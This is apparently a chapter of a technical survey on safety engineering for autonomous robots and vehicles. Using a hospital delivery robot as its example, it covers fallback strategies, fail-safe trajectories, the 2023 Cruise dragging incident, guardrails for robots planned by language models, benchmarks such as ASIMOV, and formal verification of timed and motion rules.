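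Information about uncertainty can also make a robot less overcautious. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated driver while deleting some of the nearby vehicles from its view. It learned to drive defensively all the time. When the researchers told it which vehicles might be missing, it adapted to each situation and generally finished its route faster. A real car would have to estimate which vehicles it might be missing, and its estimates could be poor.

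For the delivery robot, Rule A should use worst-case bounds on position, speed and delay, with separate values for wet and dry floors. The chance of missing a person has no such bound, so the hospital needs a measured miss rate and must decide whether it is low enough. Rule B needs probabilities for spoken consent and for doubtful alarms, and the hospital should set the thresholds. The engineers should not choose the figure of 20 on their own, because it determines how often the robot will enter a room against a patient's wishes.

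## Choosing what the robot does when a check fails

When a distance check returns "broken" or "unknown", the robot has to choose a response. A factory arm bolted to the floor can usually stop where it is, but other robots can't always do that safely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots dependable, gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a person, or holding something hot or fragile. A drone can hover, but this drains its battery and only postpones the landing. The delivery robot can stop almost anywhere, but in a fire door it would block an evacuation.

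Stopping also keeps some rules and breaks others. A robot that stands still in the corridor obeys the ban on entering a room without consent. But once an alarm gives it a duty to go in, standing still breaks Rule B. If the robot can't carry out that duty itself, the best it can do is pass it to somebody who can and make sure they have accepted it.

### What each option needs

| Option | When it helps | What it needs |
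|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The safety margin is small or uncertain | Enough distance to stop later if the margin keeps shrinking |
| Stop | Moving is the main danger | Working brakes, and a place where a stationary robot does no harm |
| Retreat | The robot is in a bad place, such as a doorway | Sensors that cover the way back, and somewhere to go |
| Replan | Another route or action may work | A safe state to wait in, and a check on the new plan |
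| Ask a person | The robot lacks a fact, such as whether a patient consents | Someone who knows the answer and has time to give it |
| Hand over | The robot can't finish the task or fulfil the duty | Someone with the information, access and time to take over |

The robot also needs enough power left to use its fallback. The survey recommends accepting a task only if the robot has enough resources to finish it and to recover from a failure. It also recommends that braking and collision protection keep working when the network or a remote computer fails.

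### A ladder of fallbacks

Zhong and colleagues define a four-step ladder for when their fixed safety check rejects every action the robot could take:

1. **Stop.** The robot carries out a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for all its operating conditions.
2. **Recover.** It reverses to the last state in which the check allowed at least one action.
3. **Replan.** It generates more possible actions, with more variety and a shorter look-ahead, and checks them.
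4. **Escalate.** It asks a person to take remote control, and saves its sensor data for later analysis.

To keep the first step available, the check rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to brake safely afterwards.

The robot tries the steps in order until one succeeds, so engineers have to define success carefully. If stopping counts as success, the robot will never reach the second step, which is reversing. Somebody may have walked into the space behind the robot since it passed, so reversing should have to pass the same check as any other movement. The order also suits only robots that can stop safely. A robot carrying a patient might need to finish lowering them onto the bed before it stops.

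Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often fallbacks occur beside the collision rate. Otherwise a robot that hardly moves would look excellent. The results of their simulated tests include both figures:

| Version | Task success | Collisions | Robot got stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check or ranking | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Fixed check only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
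| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Fixed check and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Fixed check and random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

The robot had fewer collisions when it chose at random with a check than when it used the learned ranking without one, but it completed only about half as many tasks. The fixed check on its own prevented most collisions, though it left the robot stuck more often.

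Zhong and colleagues also call for a separate figure for each step of the ladder, but they report only one per version. A hospital would need the separate figures because a robot that pauses briefly 50 times a day is much less of a burden than one that calls a nurse 50 times.

### Having a way out before moving

A ladder selects a fallback after the check has failed. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, instead require a self-driving car to have a verified way to a safe state before it follows any plan. They call this emergency manoeuvre a fail-safe trajectory. The car repeats five steps as it drives:

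1. Its ordinary planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The safety software calculates every place those road users could reach while obeying traffic law.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid all those places.
4. From that point, it plans a manoeuvre to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
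5. If this works, the car may follow the path up to that point, with the manoeuvre ready. If not, the car continues with its previous approved plan, including the manoeuvre at the end.

The proof works one cycle at a time. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle it either receives a new verified plan or continues with the old one, which already allowed for everything other road users could lawfully do.

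The manoeuvre can be a swerve instead of a stop. With the values Pek and Althoff used in their tests, a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 4 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs 28.3 m to stop before a stationary obstacle. Moving 3.5 m sideways into the next lane, at a lateral acceleration of 8 m/s², takes

0.3 + √(2 × 3.5 / 8) = 1.24 s

The car covers 17.2 m in that time, ignoring the size of the vehicles. If the next lane is free, the car can therefore wait longer before it has to act.

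*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that gentle manoeuvres are more comfortable but make the car more cautious. A car at 50 km/h takes 3.5 s to stop at 4 m/s², and 6.9 s at 2 m/s². A pedestrian moving at up to 2 m/s could cover up to 7 m during the harder stop, or 14 m during the gentler one. With the gentler manoeuvre, the car has to treat much more of the road as possibly occupied, so its check will reject more plans.

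### How often the car needed its way out

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In some, they replaced the planner with one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car stayed safe in every experiment, but the traffic was simple. They used foam dummies and simulated the movements of other road users.

To see how often the system would intervene in real traffic, they recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route into Munich and ran the check on the data afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed to find a new fail-safe trajectory. Pek and Althoff examined each case by hand:

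| Cause | Cases | Was the intervention justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The data about the surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The software failed to find a manoeuvre in a safe situation | 14 | No |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

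The average drive took 23 minutes, so 101 failures would mean about one every 14 seconds, although many probably came in clusters. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed this immediately. Drivers behind might have noticed it, but a test on recorded data can't show how they would have reacted.

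Adding the right-of-way rules would remove the largest group of false alarms. It would also weaken the guarantee, because the car would rely on other drivers giving way. Once a road user has broken a rule, the prediction allows for more ways they might move, but by then it may be too late for the car to avoid them.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the guarantee "legal safety". The car doesn't cause accidents as long as others obey the law, but someone else still may. The guarantee also depends on physical assumptions. In the BMW tests, the software used a maximum pedestrian speed of 2 m/s, which a running child can easily exceed. No traffic law limits where patients may walk in a hospital, so the delivery robot has to allow for movement in any direction.

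The extra caution may not bother passengers. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports user studies in which people felt safer and more comfortable when adaptive cruise control had the safety software.

Later systems use the same idea. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each of the car's driving behaviours supplies both a planned path and a fail-safe one, so the car has several fallbacks to choose from. *SanDRA* (2025) computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel while a language model makes the driving decisions. On a motorway, these manoeuvres can end with the car following traffic under a provably safe cruise controller instead of stopping in a fast lane.

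### Permissions that expire

A fallback is no use if the computer that should start it has crashed. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff store the last verified manoeuvre in a backup memory. If no new verified plan arrives, for whatever reason, the car carries out the stored one. This requires the steering, the brakes and the controller that reads the memory to still work.

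Approval for each plan expires, and the robot starts its fallback unless new approval arrives in time. By contrast, a robot that relies on a "stop" message keeps moving if the message is lost.

Engineers can work out the delivery robot's expiry time from its delay budget. The brakes take up to 0.02 s of the 0.3 s response time, so each approval should expire 0.28 s after the scan it relies on. If someone steps out just after that scan, the robot will start braking within 0.3 s even if its monitor has crashed. The motor controller has to enforce the expiry, because the monitor can't report its own crash.

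New approvals arrive every 0.1 s, so the robot can normally miss one without braking. A longer expiry time would prevent more unnecessary stops but increase the distance required by Rule A, from 3.08 m to 4.95 m if each approval lasted 1 s.

Some expired messages should not stop the robot. When a nearby computer does the ranking for Zhong and colleagues' robot, the robot ignores any ranking that takes more than 300 ms and continues with the fixed check alone. This happens in 0.4% of decisions.

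Consent can expire too. If a patient agrees to one visit of up to five minutes and the robot is still in the room when the time runs out, stopping in place would prolong the intrusion, so the fallback for this permission is to leave.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, and then stopped. It next tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

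Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. They found, in results published in January 2024, that the taxi's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it made the taxi pull over instead of staying where it was. The woman's feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software didn't keep track of her. In November 2023, Cruise had filed a recall of 950 vehicles with the US road safety regulator and changed the software so that the vehicles would stay still after a similar collision.

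Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The manoeuvre was dangerous here because the software based it on a wrong assessment of what had just happened. A fail-safe trajectory might not have helped, since it avoids only the people and objects in the software's model of the scene.

A fallback that involves moving therefore needs its own evidence that the way is clear, including under the vehicle. The method used for consent, comparing how bad each mistake would be, also applies here. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only if the chance that someone is trapped is below about one in 1,000. After hitting something it can't identify, a car will rarely have enough evidence that the chance is that low, so it should stay still and call for help.

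### Handing over to a person

Handing control to a person also introduces delays and errors. According to the 2026 survey, people are too slow to deal with many collisions, contacts and losses of balance, so the robot has to handle those automatically. People are more useful for unclear situations, permissions, ethical judgements and choosing how to recover, when there is time to think.

Suppose a remote operator needs 10 seconds to understand the situation and take control. At full speed, the delivery robot would travel 10 m in that time. It must therefore reach a safe state before it asks for help, and be able to stay there if nobody answers.

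An operator may also answer late or make a mistake. If 5% of requests go unanswered for too long and 2% of the answers are wrong (both figures are invented), about 7 in 100 requests will fail. The failure rate could be much higher when many robots need help at once. If a network fault stops ten robots and one operator spends two minutes on each, the last robot waits 18 minutes for help.

According to the survey, a handover should tell the person the robot's current state, the hazard it has detected, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions, and the time left to respond. The system should also record whether the person took control. Without explicit acceptance, the robot and the nurse may each wait for the other to act, leaving the alarm unanswered.

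### Fallbacks for Rules A and B

The hospital can write its fallbacks as a table and review them with the nurses who will have to respond:

| Situation | First response | If that doesn't resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: the robot may be too close to someone | Slow down until even the shortest possible distance is enough | Stop |
| Rule A: the robot is definitely too close | Brake | Stay still, or back away if the rear sensors show clear space |
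| Rule A: the scanner fails | Brake and stay still | Call staff to move the robot |
| Rule A: the robot hits something it can't identify | Stay still | Call staff, and move only after someone has looked |
| Rule B: consent is missing or uncertain, and there is no alarm | Wait outside, clear of the door | Ask the patient, then a nurse |
| Rule B: the patient withdraws consent while the robot is inside | Leave | If someone is in the way, stay still and call a nurse |
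| Rule B: the robot loses contact with the alarm system | Tell staff that it can't answer alarms, and enter only with consent | Repeat the message until someone accepts the duty |
| Both: an alarm calls the robot in, but someone is standing in the doorway | Stop at a safe distance and ask the person to move | Hand the alarm to a nurse while there is still time |

In the last case, Rule A has priority, because a robot that pushes past someone could injure them and create a second emergency. The robot still has its duty under Rule B until a nurse takes over that duty.

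As with the Simplex switch, that handover must start while the fallback can still work. Rule B gives the robot 20 seconds to enter. If a nurse needs 15 seconds to reach the room, the robot has to call within the first five. The obvious wording in the SLEEC language, "EnterRoom within 20 seconds otherwise AlertNurse", would make the robot call only after the deadline had passed, so the nurse would arrive after 35 seconds. Calling after five seconds will sometimes bring a nurse to a room that the robot then manages to enter, but that is a minor drawback in an emergency.

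The table also needs rules for when the robot may start again. The survey recommends resuming only after the problem has gone and the robot has renewed permission to act, and limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts. The delivery robot can restart by itself once a person has moved slightly beyond the minimum distance, with the extra margin there to prevent it from repeatedly stopping and starting. After a collision or a scanner fault, a staff member should inspect the robot and release it.

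## Checking robots whose plans come from language and vision models

The checks described so far compare a request such as EnterRoom with a written rule. A nurse might instead tell the delivery robot, "Take this to the man in the end bed and see if he needs anything." A language model can turn that into a plan, but entering a room is only implied, and nobody wrote a rule for "see if he needs anything".

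The possible checks depend on what the model produces. If it writes a plan in named steps, a guard can still find "enter room 14" and apply Rule B. A vision-language-action model may go straight from camera images to movements, which leaves no named step to block. A check can then limit only physical quantities such as speed, force and position, unless a separate planner calls the model for one named skill at a time.

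The meaning of a rule also depends on the scene. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* gives the example of an instruction to pick up a chainsaw, which suits a demolition robot but not one clearing a dining table. Interpreting such scenes requires a large model, which may respond too late.

People can also deliberately mislead a general model through what they say to it or place in front of its cameras. A guard therefore shouldn't depend on the planner's own description of its actions.

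### Rules in ordinary language

In 2009, roboticists explained that they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of the model's prompt. Researchers at Google DeepMind generated such lists automatically:

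1. They started with photographs of real homes and offices.
2. A model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.
3. The model wrote instructions with good, neutral and bad outcomes for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones.
4. The researchers combined the rules into constitutions, which another automatic process amended to cover finer distinctions.

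To check an instruction, the model receives the constitution, an image, a description of the situation and the instruction, and answers whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flags this as a fire hazard, cites the rule, and proposes turning off the stove first.

The researchers tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark based on such images and on hospital injury reports. Judgements made with the best constitution matched people's in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or none. About one in six still differed, although the benchmark concentrates on unusual hazards that a delivery robot would rarely meet. Automatic amendment raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

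Short constitutions rely more on the model's judgment, while long, detailed ones remained more effective when the underlying model was compromised. Neither kind forces the model to comply. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that prompting a model to behave a certain way doesn't guarantee that it will. If the same model writes the plan and checks it against the constitution, one misreading of the scene can make both the plan and the check wrong.

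### What the newer ASIMOV tests measure

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, extended the benchmark to video and to the limits of a robot's own body. For example, a model is told that its robot can lift at most 10 kg with one arm, and has to point to the objects in a picture that it can safely lift. They tested the leading models of September 2025:

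| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, average of the three top models |
| Recognise whether the danger is severe | 88.7% correct, same models |
| Judge what an action would do to the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.5 s in 56% of videos |
| Respect the robot's physical limits when pointing at objects | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

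Models that recognised a danger in text often missed it on video, where GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. Robots work from video, so the text scores overstate how well these models would do on a robot. Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, and all of them improved when they had more time to reason. Both findings make the models harder to use on a robot, which needs answers quickly.

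In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that plans a task and directs a separate action model to carry it out. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It stopped a humanoid when somebody came close and resumed work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

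Timing is still a limit. ER 2 located key events in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 s. In that time, the gap between the delivery robot and a person walking towards it shrinks by 2.5 m. Hansen and Xu describe the model's latency as "sub-second", which is fast for a model of this kind, but an extra second in Rule A's response time would raise the required distance from 3.08 m to 5.68 m.

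The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A hospital therefore could not base Rule A on any of these models.

### Translating a general rule for the current scene

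RoboGuard is a guardrail for robots that take plans from language models. It uses a language model to translate general safety rules into temporal logic formulas for the robot's current scene. Ordinary software then checks the plan against those formulas.

Suppose the delivery robot's map shows patients' rooms 12 and 14 and a storeroom, 13, and that only the patient in room 12 has consented. For this scene, the ban in Rule B becomes

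G (in room 14 → alarm in room 14)

In words, the robot may be in room 14 only while there is an alarm there. A plan to visit rooms 12, 13 and 14 fails the check, and the software can identify the step that breaks the rule. This last stage produces the same result every time, however persuasively someone words the request.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, but gives no figure for how long the translation takes. The model has to run again whenever the scene changes in a relevant way, so an assessor should ask how long the translation takes, including in the slowest cases.

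The check is only as reliable as the translation of the rules and the scene into logic. If the map labels room 14 as a storeroom, no formula will mention the room and the plan will pass. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can produce inconsistent or invented content when they convert written requirements into structured form, and that small changes in the prompt can alter the result. A goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to formalise, and a formula cannot use raw pixels. The researchers recommend an intermediate description of the scene that lists objects and their relationships. Staff could check the delivery robot's list and notice that room 14 is mislabelled.

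### A fixed guard around the planner

Qin and colleagues use no language model in the guard itself. The planner may act only by calling registered skills, such as grasping or navigation. Each skill has a record of its preconditions, required permissions, level of risk, and how to undo it. The guard handles a call in three stages:

1. **Admission.** It checks that the skill exists and that the robot may use it in its current setting.
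2. **Policy.** It compares the details of the call with fixed limits, then allows it, changes it, refuses it or refers it to a person. Near people, for example, it may allow a grasp but reduce the force and speed.
3. **Watching.** It monitors the action while it runs. If something goes wrong, it can pause the robot, undo the action or call a person.

They tested this in simulation on a robot arm with a mobile base, running 1,000 randomised trials for each method. Two of the comparison methods were their own reimplementations of RoboGuard and AutoRT. AutoRT screens proposed tasks against a hand-written constitution.

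| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during the action | Unsafe actions that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Simple rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Rebuilt AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Rebuilt RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Full guard | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

Much of the pattern in this table follows from how the researchers built the methods. The last three rows tie at 96.2% because all three use the same fixed rules to screen actions, so the test doesn't compare a language model's judgement with fixed rules. The two rebuilds detect nothing during the action because they have no component to monitor it. The results still support the point that a plan can be acceptable when the robot starts and become unsafe when somebody walks in.

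The guard blocked no legitimate actions, which Qin and colleagues attribute partly to the clear boundary between allowed and forbidden actions in their simulation. A hospital ward would have more cases where it is unclear whether an action is allowed.

### Fast checks with weak detectors

In a Python simulation, the guard's checks before an action took 0.47 microseconds on average and 0.72 at the 99th percentile. Qin and colleagues expect each call through ROS 2 to add 100 to 500 microseconds on a real robot. SLEEC@run.time averaged 76 ms, including messages between programs. None of these figures includes the time needed to find out what is happening around the robot.

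In the simulation, that work was a random draw. The researchers set a "sensitivity", and the watcher detected each violation with roughly that probability. They then varied the setting:

| Sensitivity | Violations detected | Unsafe actions that continued |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.5% | 63.1% |
| 0.5 | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 96.4% | 0% |

The checks were equally fast in every row of the table. Safety depended almost entirely on how well the detector was assumed to work, and no experiment measured how well a real one works. The table also leaves out false alarms, so it shows no drawback to maximum sensitivity. On a real robot, a detector that reacts to everything would keep stopping the work.

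The count of unsafe actions also seems incomplete. Up to a sensitivity of 0.5, the two percentages in each row add up to 79.6%, but from 0.8 they add up to 96.4%. The 16.8-point difference nearly equals the share of violations in which a person came too close, which is one in six. The watcher ignores those violations unless its sensitivity is above 0.7, and the simulation apparently didn't count them as unsafe when they were ignored. If so, the share that continued at a sensitivity of 0.2 was closer to 80% than to 63.1%.

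In the main experiment, the watcher detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, the lowest rate for any type of violation. Qin and colleagues attribute this to calibration, because the proximity signal is on only in the setting for spaces shared with people. That signal matters most for a hospital robot, and no setting should turn it off.

Checking more often helps only if each check has new information. The delivery robot's scanner produces a reading every 40 ms, and a check that takes 0.72 microseconds could run more than 50,000 times on the same reading. If the scanner missed the person, every one of those checks would let the robot continue. Spending money on a better or additional sensor would therefore improve safety more than spending it on a faster rule engine.

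### Slow judgement above fast limits

Most designs use a large model to interpret requests and scenes, with simple physical limits underneath. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the upper layer reasons about meaning, and separate lower-level systems handle hazards such as collisions. Qin and colleagues likewise leave reflexes such as collision avoidance to the motor controller. The reason, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), is that even a correct safety decision is useless if it comes too late.

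The physical limits remain in force when the upper layer is slow, but they can't correct its reading of the scene. If the model mistakes a patient's room for a storeroom, the limits will keep the robot at a safe speed but won't stop it from entering. The reading can also become outdated. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a robot's target may have moved by the time the robot acts, and that designers must decide when a new observation should replace a sequence of actions under way.

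*When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) tested this problem with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that plans small movements in batches of 50. At 20 movements a second, each batch covers 2.5 s, but the robot replaces it after 0.5 s. Computing a batch takes 221 ms on a consumer graphics card, so some movements rely on an image about 0.7 s old, and a person could walk more than a metre in that time.

In simulation, the researchers moved the camera by up to 60° and added up to 400 ms of delay. The two changes together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. A developer who tested slow computers only in a familiar scene would miss the most dangerous combination, a slow computer in a new scene.

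Delay is more dangerous when people are moving around the robot. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models in a simulated city where pedestrians and vehicles kept moving while the models computed. The models completed most of their tasks, but in the hardest setting 99.3% of episodes had a safety event. In the tabletop tests of *When Delay Meets Drift*, only 0.5% to 5% of runs finished the task but broke a safety limit, probably because objects on a table stay put until the robot acts. *RT-Safe* also found that further training substantially reduced collisions, so the poor result is not inherent to such models.

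For the delivery robot, engineers could give each answer a maximum age and decide in advance what happens when it expires.

| Question | What answers it | Maximum age | If there is no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there room to stop? | Distance check on motor commands | 0.1 s | Brake |
| May the robot enter this room? | Fixed rule using the map, the patient's record and the alarm system | 10 minutes for the record, 2 s for alarms | Stay out, and tell staff if the alarm link is down |
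| Is there an unusual hazard ahead, such as a spill? | Vision-language model | 2 s | Drive slowly |
| What does the nurse's request mean? | Language model | Until the request or the scene changes | Ask the nurse |

The age of the model's answer, like that of other sensor data, counts from when the camera took the picture. Even an answer within its age limit can be out of date, because someone could walk 3.2 m into a corridor in the 2 s after the camera showed it was empty. The model's answer should therefore be allowed to slow or stop the robot, but never to reduce the distance that Rule A requires. A wrong or late answer then usually delays the robot instead of removing a protection.

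This one-way arrangement doesn't work for duties to act, such as getting help for a patient who seems to have collapsed. The robot can alert a nurse immediately, which does little harm if the model is wrong, and enter the room only if the alarm system or the nurse summons it.

### Learned judges or fixed rules

Learned judges can recognise hazards that nobody listed. No hospital will write a rule against every dangerous combination of objects, foods and allergies, and Feng and colleagues found that even experts leave gaps. A model can also explain in words a nurse understands why it flagged a hazard. Replies that are each acceptable can still drift into inappropriate advice over a conversation, so Ramnauth and colleagues used a second model to observe conversational systems in home autism therapy and in schools.

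The advantage of fixed rules is that people can check them. Engineers can test every combination of a small rule's conditions, measure its longest running time, and find out afterwards why it blocked an action. Nobody can do this for all the pictures and sentences a large model might receive. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the choice as between broad coverage with weak enforcement and limited coverage with strong enforcement.

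Fixed rules often depend on learned components too. A rule about people needs a person detector, and RoboGuard uses a language model to write its formulas. But engineers can test a detector for one defined condition, such as "a person is within 3 m", far more thoroughly than a general judgement that a scene is safe. This is a good reason to leave the final decision to fixed rules wherever the hospital can define the condition.

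For everything else, a learned judge is the only check available. The delivery robot should use one that can object to actions and ask for help. Whether the judge should ever be allowed to approve an action that could injure someone depends on how often it misses dangers when using the robot's own cameras on the ward and on its longest response time, neither of which benchmark scores provide.

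## Proving that the bounds hold

Engineers can prove things about a fixed rule that they can't prove about a learned judge. A proof about a robot needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, a property that must always hold, and a set of assumptions. For Rule A, these could be:

| Part | Rule A |
|---|---|
| Model | The robot drives at up to 1.0 m/s, starts to brake within 0.3 s, and then slows by at least 1.0 m/s every second |
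| Property | The robot has always stopped by the time a person reaches it |
| Assumptions | The scanner detects everyone, measured distances are at most 0.2 m too long, and nobody walks faster than 1.6 m/s |

If the wheels slip on a wet floor, the mathematics is still correct, but the proof no longer applies to the real robot.

The best method depends on the property to be proved. Model checking examines every possible run of a finite model, which suits decision logic such as Rule B. Theorem proving uses algebra to cover every speed and distance at once, so it suits motion. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a failure is, which helps when sensor errors are random.

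### What the robot believes

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine to model-check it. Their tool explores every possible execution of the program itself, so the world had to be finite. They used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre, and started the robot and two "humans" along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

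They couldn't prove that no human ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human it needed to reach. They did prove a weaker property for each human: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

They then exported the program to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The first human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of 71.9%, mainly because the robot's first move took it to a far corner. The proved property still held for this program.

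Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine outside the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and every combination of four bad outcomes for each, which makes 65,536 cases. The engine never selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole unless it predicted the same for every other action. This shows that the engine ranks outcomes as its designers intended, whatever the surroundings, but doesn't show that its predictions are right.

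For Rule B, the equivalent property would be that the robot never enters a room while it believes that consent is missing and that there is no alarm. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes proofs of this kind as showing that the program never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. Such a proof rules out wrongful entries caused by faulty logic, but a robot with an outdated patient record could still enter the room of someone who had refused.

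### Checking a design against timed rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues check a robot's design against its SLEEC rules, including their deadlines. Engineers draw the control software as a state machine in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots. A tool translates the diagram into the same kind of timed process as the rules. The checker FDR4 then tests whether each rule allows every sequence of events the design can produce. If a rule doesn't, FDR4 returns a sequence that breaks it.

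| Robot | Rules left after removing conflicts and redundancies | Rules checked against the design | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting drone | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Dressing robot | 16 | 5 | 1 |

Most of the rules were not checked because they refer to abilities that these designs lack. The researchers had encouraged the experts who wrote the rules to imagine future versions of the robots.

Under its rule, the drone must fly home when its battery is critical, unless a person is nearby and the temperature is above a limit, in which case it must sound its alarm. As designed, the drone flew home without checking again for people, so the design needs changing.

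In the dressing robot, a rule conflicted with a separate design requirement. If the user abandons dressing, the rule gives them two minutes to agree to try again before the robot calls for support. The design also requires the robot to complete a call within one minute if the user falls and agrees to it. FDR4 found a sequence in which the user falls, the robot starts the call, and the user then abandons dressing. The rule then forbids the call for two minutes, so the robot can't meet the one-minute deadline.

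A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict and should be relaxed. This removes the conflict, but someone who has fallen may wait longer for help. The team could instead have added a defeater that cancels the two-minute wait when someone has fallen. The checker can find the contradiction, but people have to decide which rule to change.

The checks took 14 seconds for the drone and about 14 minutes for the dressing robot, on a server with two terabytes of memory. Long deadlines need more computation because the model counts every second separately, and each measure can change in any second. For Rule B, which has limits of 20 and 60 seconds, counting in steps of 20 seconds would reduce 60 steps to three. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest this shortcut for comparing rules but had not built it into their tools. Steps that long would also be too coarse for a design that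 has to react within a few seconds.

### Proving the RSS distance

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the RSS distance for cars in the same lane. Their model alternates between control decisions and motion described by differential equations. While the gap is safe, each car may choose any acceleration within its limits, so one proof covers every controller that respects those limits.

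The proof relies on a condition that stays true throughout the drive. If the following car is at position x₁ with speed v₁, and the lead car is at x₂ with speed v₂, then x₁ ≤ x₂ and

x₁ + v₁² / 2a_brake,min ≤ x₂ + v₂² / 2a_brake,max

The second part means that if both cars braked now, the following car at the rate RSS requires and the lead car as hard as it can, the following car would stop behind the lead car. The argument has three steps:

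1. The condition holds at the start, because the cars start with a safe gap.
2. If it holds before a control decision, it still holds after the motion that follows, whatever the cars do within their limits.
3. While it holds, the cars have not collided.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved safety for two cars driving towards each other, where both have to brake. They showed that the distances are the smallest safe ones, because if the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. Engineers who want a shorter gap therefore have to change a parameter, for example by shortening the response time.

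The proof for cars travelling in the same direction assumes, like Hasuo's, that the lead car can brake harder than the following car has to. It doesn't cover cut-ins or swerves. The model requires a car to stop before it reverses, but a car can drift left and then right without stopping, so the same argument doesn't apply to sideways movement.

A real controller must pick one acceleration from the range that the model allows. If every choice lies within that range, the safety proof applies to the controller too. Strauss and Mitsch proved this for a simple controller that always accelerates as hard as permitted while the gap is safe. They also proved that their translation into Python code preserves safety, as long as the computer's rounded numbers behave like exact ones.

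### Adding the sensors' error rates

When a sensor fails at random, engineers can add its measured error rates to the model. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and neural network with a table of how often the network produces each output in each situation. The model checker PRISM combines this table with a model of the controller and the robot's motion to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model for each environmental condition. A hospital could build one for day and one for night.

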